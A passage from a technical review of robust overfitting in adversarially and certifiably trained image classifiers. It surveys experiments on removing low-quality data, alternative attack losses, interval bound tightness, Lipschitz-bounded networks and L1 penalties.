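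Their definition of a small loss is broad. At a cross-entropy of 1.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so it may well be misclassifying the image. A hard image that the network is still memorising can therefore count as a small-loss image.

Leaving out small-loss images, unlike removing a fixed set of images, stops the network from reducing the loss on any image much further once that loss is small. This would prevent it from memorising hard images as well as from training needlessly on easy ones, so the experiment doesn't rule out the memorisation account. The other experiment is harder to reconcile with that account, because removing hard images before the network had memorised them should have helped.

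### Removing low-quality images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, decided in advance which images to remove. They measured an image's quality by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly. They combined the results of several runs to rank the images, and found that the order was similar across random seeds, training methods and architectures. The least stable images tended to look ambiguous, but after inspecting them the researchers concluded that they weren't simply mislabelled.

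One experiment split the CIFAR-10 training set into a more stable half and a less stable half, with the same number of images from each class. Adversarial training on the more stable half produced a robust network with almost no decline, in sharp contrast to training on the other half. In standard training, the less stable half led to higher natural accuracy.

This comparison comes closest to explaining why robust training overfits more. Difficult training images help an ordinary network perform better on new images, but the same images appear to help an adversarially trained network very little.

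Dong, Liu and Shang then removed progressively more images, starting with the least stable, and trained a new network each time. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the images for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number at random usually did not prevent the decline.

With PGD training, removing low-quality images that made up as much as 40% of CIFAR-10, or 60% of CIFAR-100, lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy by less than one point. Removing only the very worst images even improved the result on CIFAR-10. Removing images at random quickly made the network less robust, as one would expect from Schmidt and colleagues' work. More data helps, but some images contribute much more than others.

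This experiment is the clearest of the three because it has a random control and removes a fixed set of images, but it has gaps. Oddly, more images had to be removed to eliminate the decline in TRADES, which usually declines less than PGD training. The proportion removed is also much larger than the roughly 10% of training images that Lee and Chung found to be unlearnable for an 18-layer ResNet. If low-quality images cause the decline, many of them must be ones that a network can sometimes learn to classify robustly.

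Dong, Liu and Shang conjecture that as the network learns low-quality images, it forgets robust features it had learned earlier. Removing images does not show whether this happens.

### Does the attack maximise the wrong loss?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the fault lies in the attack. An attacker wants the network to give the wrong answer, but whether it does is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so PGD maximises cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy is a sensible substitute for the network to minimise because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error, so the error must be low when the bound is low. But raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise the error.

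Their example can be put in numbers. Suppose there are ten classes and the attack can produce either of two outputs:

- The network gives the correct class 11%, one wrong class 9%, and each of the others 10%. Its answer is right, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21.
- The network gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. Its answer is wrong, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.49 = 0.71.

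An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first output and misses the adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. Their attack, BETA, maximises this difference separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the true maximum is above zero, the point that reaches it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. The network still trains on cross-entropy, but at the point BETA has found. In practice BETA takes gradient steps, so like PGD it can miss the true maximum. It also takes more compute, since on CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches per image instead of one.

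In experiments with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy under ordinary PGD training fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, measured with ten-step PGD. Under BETA training, it fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. BETA nearly eliminated the decline but did not improve accuracy at the best checkpoint.

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of attack. Robey and colleagues also tested the networks with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Against APGD, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell only from 44.36% to 42.62%, and BETA's advantage at the last checkpoint was 1.5 points instead of 5.5. The final PGD-trained network also did better against APGD than against ordinary PGD, which is strange because APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

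Robey and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong attack loss. Adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 uses the same loss, but the decline there is slight or absent. Temporal ensembling and removing low-quality images also stopped most of the decline without replacing cross-entropy in the attack.

BETA may work partly because it makes training less demanding. PGD searches for the point with the highest cross-entropy, so if both attacks worked perfectly, the cross-entropy at BETA's point would be no higher than at PGD's. The network would then be under less pressure to fit its most difficult images. This could connect BETA to the memorisation account, but the experiments don't test that link.

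### Theoretical results from 2026

The proof of harmless overfitting in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* rests on a condition that links the number of training examples, N, to the signal-to-noise ratio of the data, SNR:

N × SNR² must be at least some constant

In the paper's model, each image consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal that identifies the class, and the rest contain only noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. Because the ratio is squared, data with half the SNR requires four times as many examples.

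The perturbation radius, here an ℓ2 limit on each patch, also matters. If it is small compared with the signal, the transformer learns to give more attention to the patch with the signal. At a moderate radius, attention stays spread almost evenly over the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit harmlessly, but it needs a higher N × SNR² and takes longer to train. Once the radius is as large as the signal, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

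The paper tests the condition on synthetic data, with 2 to 22 training examples and SNRs from 0.16 to 16. Robust test accuracy was high where N × SNR² was large and low where it was small, with a clear boundary between the two. Experiments on real images with added noise, including CIFAR-10, showed a similar pattern.

This agrees well with the sample-size account. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, SNR is about d^(−1/4) at the highest noise level they allow, so the condition becomes N ≥ C√d for some constant C. That is the same order as their requirement at a fixed radius, although the two models differ in other ways. But the transformer result uses the same condition for low natural error as for low robust error, so it doesn't explain why robust training should need more data. It mainly shows that a perfect fit becomes harmful when the data is too scarce or too noisy.

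A second line of theory starts from the law of robustness. Under this law, roughly, a model can fit noisy training data very closely and remain smooth only if it has far more parameters than the fit alone requires. A smooth model has a small Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this law to the generalisation gap under attack.

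Their argument uses squared loss and begins with a simple bound. An attack of radius ε can change the output of the model by at most L × ε. It follows that

robust training loss ≤ (√(clean training loss) + L × ε)²

Label noise sets a minimum loss on new data for every model. If that minimum is 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.04 and L × ε is 0.1, then the robust training loss is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The robust loss on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth enough model whose clean training loss is below the minimum must therefore have a gap under attack too.

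They also find that, across all functions of a given smoothness, such a close fit requires L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. This matches the earlier result without attacks. If they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius and how small that loss is.

The practical implications are limited so far. The paper has no experiments and doesn't cover cross-entropy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input values per image, so n^(1/d) is about 1.004 and the growth with n is negligible. The lower bound on the gap also shrinks as the radius increases. More and colleagues therefore show that overfitting to clean data can produce a robust gap, but not that training against attacks widens it.

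### Which explanations are compatible?

The sample-size, memorisation and data-quality accounts are compatible, and Lee and Chung's argument about unlearnable images connects them. The shortage of data would explain the large gap, and the decline would come from the network memorising, late in training, the images it couldn't learn in a general way. The transformer theory is consistent with this, since it predicts that fitting the data closely does harm when the data contain too little signal.

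The experiments conflict mainly over the role of hard images. Part of the conflict comes from how hard images are defined, because an image can have a large loss at epoch 100 and a small one by epoch 200. That would explain why Yu and colleagues found that images whose loss became small late in training caused most of the overfitting. But when they removed large-loss images at about epoch 100, the overfitting remained, whereas it disappeared when Dong, Liu and Shang removed the least stable images. These two groups of images should overlap considerably.

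The difference may come from how each team chose its images. The loss at one point in a single run is a much noisier measure of difficulty than a ranking based on several complete runs. Yu and colleagues also removed images within particular ranges of loss, which may have left many hard images behind. Removing equal numbers of images by both methods, with the same network and training schedule, would test this directly.

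Robey and colleagues' explanation conflicts with the others only if it claims that the attack loss is the whole cause of the decline. That claim can't be right if other changes stop the decline without altering the attack loss. The attack loss could still affect how strongly training pushes the network to memorise, in which case changing the attack and removing hard images would both weaken that push.

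## Do certifiably trained networks overfit as well?

Certifiably trained networks can overfit too, but they can also fit even their training data poorly. Mao and colleagues report that networks trained with settings from the literature "frequently show strong overfitting patterns". They tuned the L1 penalty for this reason, but they give no training and validation figures to show the overfitting and don't say which methods or radii were affected.

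Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives useful bounds only if the network's weights nearly meet strict conditions. At a large perturbation radius, this can leave the network too constrained to fit its training images. SABR and MTL-IBP loosen the constraint to gain accuracy, but this also allows more overfitting.

### How interval bounds restrict the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how precise the intervals are with a ratio called propagation tightness:

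propagation tightness = radius of the optimal interval / radius of the IBP interval

The optimal interval is the smallest one that contains every output the network can produce for inputs within the perturbation radius. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means its interval is far too wide.

For example, suppose a network without ReLUs computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so y = 2x₁. If each input can change by 1, y can change by 2. But IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. Each can change by 2, so IBP allows y to change by 4, and the tightness is 2/4 = 0.5.

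The interval is too wide because x₂ reaches y by two paths with opposite signs. A linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ has an optimal radius of |W₂W₁|ε and an IBP radius of |W₂| |W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so paths with opposite signs can't cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for such a network only if, for each input and output, the nonzero products of the weights along the connecting paths all have the same sign.

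This is a severe restriction. Suppose no weight is zero, and a d × d table lists the combined effect of each input on each output. Any two rows and two columns of the table meet in four entries, and if IBP is exact, an even number of those entries must be negative. The network therefore can't output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which have three positive signs and one negative. The signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 out of 10,000. Zero weights relax the restriction, because a path through one contributes nothing.

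In a ReLU network, tightness varies from image to image. If the change to an image is small enough, no ReLU switches on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and the same calculation applies. On a small MNIST network, this local estimate was off by at most about 0.5% at radii up to the one used in training.

Tightness is low before training. A two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons and random weights has an expected tightness of about 0.056. Expected tightness falls in proportion to 1/√width, and exponentially with depth. IBP training can raise tightness to 0.98 by pushing the weights close to the restricted sign patterns.

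### Signs of underfitting

Mao, Müller and colleagues compared several training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. One of them, IBP-R, uses interval bounds only as a weak regulariser. The IBP-R accuracies below come from earlier work.

| Method | Radius | Tightness | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
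| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy does the same at 2/255, but at 8/255 it is highest for the two methods with the highest tightness. SABR is meant to loosen the constraint, but at 8/255 its tightness is barely lower than IBP's, so it probably can't overfit much more than IBP there.

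*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports that certified training leads to higher natural and robust test error than adversarial training in most of the tasks studied. Either overfitting or underfitting could cause this, and the only way to tell which is to check performance on the training images.

In one experiment, Mao, Müller and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. That share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though more layers should help a network fit its training data. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. The deeper networks were underfitting, apparently because training had to constrain them more to keep the bounds usable.

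Widening the seven-layer network worked better. As it grew from half to 16 times the usual width, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by less and less, while tightness gradually fell.

Mao and colleagues looked for a different sign of underfitting in their benchmark, the share of neurons that an unaltered image activates. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods activated more neurons at the larger radius, and they conclude that current methods don't use the network's capacity well in that setting. This is weaker evidence of underfitting than a poor fit to the training images, because on MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP activated fewer neurons than IBP but had higher natural and certified accuracy.

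### Loosening the constraint

SABR makes it easy to study looser constraints because one setting controls the size of the box it propagates. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues started with a box that filled the whole allowed region. As they shrank it, tightness dropped sharply, and natural and certified accuracy both rose until the box had 0.4 times the full radius, where tightness fell below 0.5. Mao and colleagues later found a similar pattern for SABR and MTL-IBP. Loosening the constraint improves both accuracies at first, but past a certain point natural accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy drops steeply.

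Tightness depends mainly on the radius of the propagated box, and much less on the perturbation radius. Mao and colleagues' SABR settings for CIFAR-10 use a box radius of 0.3/255 for the 2/255 task and 5.6/255 for the 8/255 task. The box radius is therefore almost 19 times as large in the second task, although the perturbation radius is only four times as large. So the constraint is much stronger at 8/255, even though SABR is designed to relax it.

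They also compared tightness with certified accuracy for the certified networks in their benchmark. At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, there was no clear relation. The benchmark covers only six certified training methods, which differ in more than tightness, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

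At 8/255 there was also very little difference in certified accuracy to explain. Five of the six methods scored between 35.11% and 35.41%, and the sixth scored 32.59%. The standard deviation across three random seeds was as high as 0.62 points for a single method. At 2/255 the scores ranged more widely, from 55.99% to 64.41%.

All these scores are for held-out images. They suggest that a looser constraint reduces underfitting at small radii, but they don't show how much overfitting it adds. The L1 weights that Mao and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 provide indirect evidence. They are zero for every certified method at 8/255 but positive at 2/255, as one would expect if the less constrained networks overfit more.

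A direct test would compare certified accuracy on training images and new images, but this takes a lot of computation. Certifying 10,000 images for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 75 hours, so the 50,000 training images would take about 16 days at that pace. IBP alone is much faster, but it certifies less than 1% of images for this network.

### Measured gaps in Lipschitz-bounded networks

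Certification is far cheaper for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Their design guarantees a known Lipschitz constant L, usually 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this leads to a proof. For ℓ2 changes, the predicted class can't change within

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

With L = 1, the highest score must exceed the second-highest by about 0.2 to certify an image at the commonly used radius of 36/255. Checking this takes only one pass through the network.

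Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four architectures of this kind on CIFAR-10. SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet resist ℓ2 changes of 36/255. The researchers measured the generalisation gap in natural accuracy at each network's best epoch, but they give exact gaps only for SortNet and plot the others.

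SortNet's gap was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 points without it. Its natural accuracy on the test images was 53.38% with dropout and 56.09% without it, so its accuracy on the training images must have been roughly 58% and 69%. A certified network can therefore overfit even when it fits its training data poorly, as SortNet did without dropout, when it misclassified almost a third of its training images.

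Removing dropout also reduced SortNet's certified accuracy on test images from 39.72% to 37.44%, even though the network fit the training images more closely and its natural accuracy rose.

Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a gap in natural accuracy of at most 13.4 points on CIFAR-10. By this measure, SortNet without dropout may overfit about as much. The 49-point gap quoted earlier for adversarial training is in adversarial accuracy, so it isn't comparable.

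Robust overfitting, however, was almost absent. Certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within 0.5 points of its best value, whereas Rice and colleagues' network lost 8.2 points of adversarial accuracy between its best and last epochs. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that "robust overfitting is not an issue" for the methods they tested. Training SortNet for 6,000 epochs instead of 3,000 reduced its certified accuracy by only 0.7 points with dropout and 0.9 points without.

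De Palma and Durand (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that a certified training method tuned for the purpose could also prevent catastrophic overfitting in training on one-step attacks. But this doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in performance between training and test images.

### Generated images and dropout

If a shortage of data causes the gap, extra images should narrow it. Generated images had already improved adversarial training, so Altstidl and colleagues tried them in certified training. They added 1, 5 or 10 million images generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 70% generated and 30% real.

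For each architecture, the table shows the configuration that gained the most certified accuracy. The two networks in each row are the same size and were trained for the same number of epochs.

| Architecture | Natural accuracy, without → with generated images (%) | Certified accuracy, without → with generated images (%) | Certified gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.19 → 62.02 | 34.00 → 37.53 | 3.53 |
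| SortNet with dropout | 53.36 → 52.41 | 39.05 → 40.70 | 1.65 |
| SortNet without dropout | 54.81 → 54.75 | 36.50 → 41.78 | 5.28 |
| LOT | 76.49 → 80.98 | 63.63 → 68.66 | 5.03 |
| GloroNet | 79.33 → 80.28 | 65.21 → 68.12 | 2.91 |

The extra images also helped on CIFAR-100, where SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28% and the other three architectures gained 1.1 to 3.6 points.

Networks with a larger gap in natural accuracy before the extra images were added usually gained more certified accuracy from them. When Altstidl and colleagues fitted a separate line to each model, the slopes were similar but the intercepts differed. So the gap helps to predict which version of an architecture will gain more, but it can't predict the gain for a new architecture until someone has measured that architecture's intercept.

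With either 1 million or 10 million generated images, most of the gap disappeared in all four architectures. LOT classified more test images correctly, while the radii it could certify stayed about the same. SortNet without dropout could certify larger radii, but its natural accuracy on test images didn't rise, so its gap must have closed mainly because accuracy on the training data fell.

The extra images also reversed the effect of dropout. Without them, removing dropout lowered SortNet's certified accuracy by 2.3 points at 3,000 epochs and 2.6 points at 6,000. With them, removing dropout raised it by 0.1 to 1.4 points in all six combinations of training length and number of generated images. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed alone can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so any one of these gains is weak evidence. The reversal across all six comparisons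 is better evidence that regularisation can help when data is scarce but lower accuracy when there is more.

### Networks that memorise their training data robustly

SortNet may fit its training images poorly because Lipschitz-bounded networks lack the capacity to do better. Earlier researchers had suspected such a limit, and Prach and Lampert (2024) tested for it in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, both with L = 1, to fit CIFAR-10 as robustly as possible. Training ran for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (the usual random crops and flips), using a loss that required the correct class to lead by √2. That lead is enough to certify an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255.

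Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. So Lipschitz-bounded networks can overfit heavily in certified accuracy, at least for ℓ2 perturbations. Prach and Lampert point out that this only shows the networks have enough capacity for the current amount of data, and that a much larger dataset might need larger networks.

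Underfitting in such networks may therefore have more to do with how people train them than with the limit on L. In a version of the task with simplified images, data augmentation alone lowered certified accuracy on the training set from 97% to 64%. This doesn't show whether the same is true of IBP, which constrains the weights differently.

Prach and Lampert attribute the poor test results mainly to a lack of data. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with the same total computation, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy on the test images.

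They also prove that robustness can require an enormous amount of data. In their construction, every feature but one is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination of these features. The last feature is tiny, but its sign always gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to be right every time, but a small attack can set the feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 23 features, the large ones have about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and any classifier can only guess on the rest.

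CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the data ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variation. An ordinary network given only these components classified just 43% of test images correctly, but a Lipschitz-bounded network could still reach the 97% certified training accuracy mentioned above. The components after the 512th together contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them reached 85% test accuracy.

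The large features are thus enough to memorise the training images robustly, but they help little in classifying new ones. Many of the features that do generalise are too small for a robust network to use. When Prach and Lampert removed components 17 to 512, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on test images and the robust network reached 35%.

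## Why might an L1 penalty help a robust network generalise?

As in the sample-size problem, an ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the L1 norm of its weights, Σ|w|. An L1 penalty shrinks this same sum. The connection is much looser for deep networks.

### What an ℓ∞ attack does to a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes w·x + b and predicts class +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. Its margin on an example with label y is y × (w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. An attack can lower the margin by up to ε|wᵢ| through each input i, and these losses add up:

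worst-case margin = y × (w·x + b) − ε × Σ|w|

The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 1, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. But their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so an attack at ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If both classifiers start with a margin of 0.15 on some image, only the first still classifies it correctly after the attack.

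The difference grows with the number of inputs, d. If d equal weights have an L2 norm of 1, each is 1/√d and their L1 norm is √d, the largest possible for that L2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so √d is about 55. At ε = 8/255, an attack lowers the margin by 0.03 if all the weight is on one input and by 1.74 if it is spread evenly.

Other attacks lower the margin in proportion to other norms of the weights, called dual norms. An ℓ2 attack lowers it by ε times the L2 norm. An ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight. The evenly spread weights in the example are therefore safer against an ℓ1 attack, losing 0.05 instead of 0.1.

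### Why add a penalty to adversarial training?

Adversarial training of a linear classifier already discourages a large L1 norm. For logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the loss under the worst attack is

ln(1 + exp(ε × Σ|w| − y × (w·x + b)))

Here the L1 norm is inside the loss, so its influence fades as the classifier becomes more confident. Suppose the margin without an attack is 5, the L1 norm Σ|w| is 2 and ε is 0.1. The attack then raises the loss from 0.0067 to only 0.0082. A separate L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 would add 0.2, whatever the margin.

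This could matter for overfitting because, late in adversarial training, a network may fit most of its training images confidently even under attack. The loss on those images then does little to keep the weights small, but an L1 penalty continues to shrink them. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a drawback, because the penalty still acts when the margin is already good enough.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) extends the connection to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Giving each input its own perturbation size is asymptotically equivalent to giving each weight its own L1 penalty.

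### Rademacher complexity and the number of inputs

So far the argument concerns robustness on a given image. Whether the penalty also narrows the gap between training and new images depends on how easily the classifier can fit noise, which Rademacher complexity measures. To calculate it, give each of the n training examples a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the classifier f, from the set under consideration, whose outputs best match the signs. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

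R = (1/n) × average over σ of [ max over f of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If every output is +1 or −1, a set of classifiers that can reproduce any pattern of signs has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one classifier has a complexity of 0.

A standard theorem connects this to generalisation. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and R is the complexity of the losses, then with high probability every classifier in the set satisfies

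loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2R + a small term

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the small term is about 0.02. The theorem also holds for worst-case losses under attack, so the question is how much an attack increases R.

Yin and colleagues answer this for linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm, (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p), of at most W. They compare the complexity of the margins with an attack (R_adv) and without one (R), and prove that

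R_adv ≤ R + ε × W × d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

They also prove that R_adv is at least R and at least a fixed fraction of the added term. With a limit on the L2 norm, p is 2 and the added term grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs. With a limit on the L1 norm, p is 1 and the exponent is zero, so the added term doesn't depend on d. For any p above 1, some dependence on d is unavoidable.

An attack subtracts the same amount, ε × Σ|w|, from the margin on every example. Complexity here measures how well the margins can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the n examples, and one sign usually outnumbers the other by something like √n. If there are more minuses, large weights improve the match, and if there are more pluses, small weights do. This increases the complexity by up to about ε × Σ|w| / √n. An L2 limit of W allows Σ|w| to be as large as W√d, where d is the number of weights.

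The theorem describes the largest gap any classifier in the set could have, which may be much larger than the gap of the classifier that training finds. It also doesn't show that the best classifier has a small L1 norm. In the sample-size problem of Schmidt and colleagues, every feature can carry an equally strong signal. Concentrating the weight on a few features would then make the classifier more sensitive to noise without weakening the attack relative to the margin. An L1 penalty should help more when a few inputs carry most of the signal.

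### A smaller gap, but unknown test accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST. They first trained linear classifiers on the worst-case cross-entropy plus λ × Σ|w|. To make overfitting easier to see, they used only 1,000 training images per run, with a new sample for each of ten runs at every setting. They didn't need PGD because the worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula. They tried λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 at radii up to 0.03. The gap between training and test adversarial accuracy ranged from roughly 5 to 35 points and shrank as λ increased.

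They also varied the number of pixels without a penalty, reducing the usual 784 to 196 and expanding it to 3,136 while keeping the ℓ2 length of each image the same. In the expanded images, a pixel with value a became four pixels with value a/2. The gap grew with the number of pixels, as the theorem suggests. But the attacker could still change each pixel by ε even when its value was halved, so the attack was twice as strong relative to the pixel values. Extra inputs increase the gap in the theorem for the same reason.

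The other test of the penalty used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Yin and colleagues trained it on the full MNIST training set with PGD, at radii of 0.05 and 0.2. The gap again fell as they raised λ, this time up to 0.008, but it was small to begin with, at around 5 points or less.

Neither experiment shows whether the penalty improved accuracy on new images. Yin and colleagues plot training accuracy minus test accuracy and don't report test accuracy separately. This gap would also shrink if the penalty only made the classifier worse on its training images. For example, a very large λ would push all the weights to zero. The classifier would then give every image the same scores and get about 10% right on both sets, so the gap would almost disappear.

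When Goodfellow and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularisation benefit. Their network and penalty differed from those of Yin and colleagues, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable.

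### Which norm to penalise as attacks get stronger

Better evidence that an L1 penalty can reduce error on new data, and not just the gap, comes from Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They study linear classifiers trained adversarially on Gaussian data, with labels that follow a hidden linear rule, possibly with some noise. They let the number of examples and the number of features grow together at a fixed ratio, n/d, and derive equations that give the exact robust error in this limit. They then compare penalties of the form

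λ × Σ|w|^r

where r = 1 gives an L1 penalty and r = 2 an L2 penalty. They choose the best λ for each r, so a badly tuned penalty can't distort the comparison.

When data was scarce, the L1 penalty gave lower robust error under ℓ∞ attacks than penalties with r = 2 or r = 3. To see why, Vilucchio and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right before an attack but wrong after it. Boundary error approached zero as the number of examples per feature (n/d) approached zero, but only with the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty when the perturbation radius was large and n/d was small.

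With as many examples as features, the best r fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack grew stronger, so the best penalty at intermediate radii lay between L2 and L1.

Strong attacks and scarce data are also the conditions in which robust networks tend to overfit, so this is the best theoretical case for the penalty. But these comparisons use the λ that minimises robust error on new data, and the analysis doesn't imply that training and test performance match at that value.

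### Do sparser architectures generalise better?

An L1 penalty tends to make weights sparse, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, link sparse weights to robustness in deep networks. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and tested them against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Their main measure was worst-case accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, which both use transformer-style attention layers, had the highest worst-case accuracy and the sparsest weights, while ResNets had much denser weights.

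| Architecture | Natural accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ AutoAttack accuracy (%) | ℓ2 PGD accuracy (%) | ℓ1 PGD accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| Wide ResNet | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| ResNet | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |

Liu and colleagues explain this with Yin and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem is about the gap between performance on training data and on new data under an ℓ∞ attack. Worst-case accuracy mostly reflects how well robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. The two sparse networks did worse than the ResNets against the ℓ∞ attack but much better against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and in the linear case sparse weights give no special protection against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

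A more direct test was to add an L1 penalty to the adversarial training of a ResNet. The penalty improved robustness by only about 2 points, while the ResNet trails PVTv2 by 19 points in worst-case accuracy. Natural accuracy fell as the penalty grew stronger, and robust accuracy was highly sensitive to λ. Liu and colleagues concluded that attention layers would be a better way to get sparse weights than an added penalty.

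### Narrower intervals in certified training

An L1 penalty might have a second benefit in certified training, because smaller absolute weights lead to narrower interval bounds. This follows from the arithmetic of interval bound propagation, not from an experiment.

In the method of Gowal and colleagues, a linear layer turns an input box of radius ε into an interval for each neuron. The interval's radius is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the neuron's inputs, the same product as in the attack on a linear classifier. For example, a neuron with weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 has an interval of radius 0.1 at ε = 0.1. Setting the smallest weight to zero reduces the radius to 0.09. ReLU never widens an interval, so the next layer receives intervals no wider than these and multiplies their radii by its own absolute weights.

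Narrower intervals don't help if the class scores shrink by the same proportion. Halving every weight in a seven-layer ReLU network without bias terms makes both the final intervals and the differences between the scores 128 times smaller, so IBP certifies the same images as before. The penalty helps only if it removes weights that widen the intervals more than they help to separate the classes.

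The earlier example network, with h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂, has weights of this kind. The x₂ terms cancel but double the width of the IBP interval. Setting both x₂ weights to zero leaves y unchanged, makes the interval exact and reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 6 to 4. An L1 penalty would push both weights to exactly zero, which an L2 penalty seldom does.

The IBP loss also discourages wide intervals, so the penalty probably adds most when that loss has little weight. Mao and colleagues' settings for MTL-IBP fit this, since they used the penalty only at 2/255, where the IBP weight was much smaller than at 8/255. But their choice would make sense whether the penalty reduces overfitting or tightens the bounds. Comparing propagation tightness with and without the penalty would help show which effect matters more. Kaulen and colleagues also include an L1 penalty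 in their search for good settings because it has already helped in certified training.

### Where the linear argument breaks down

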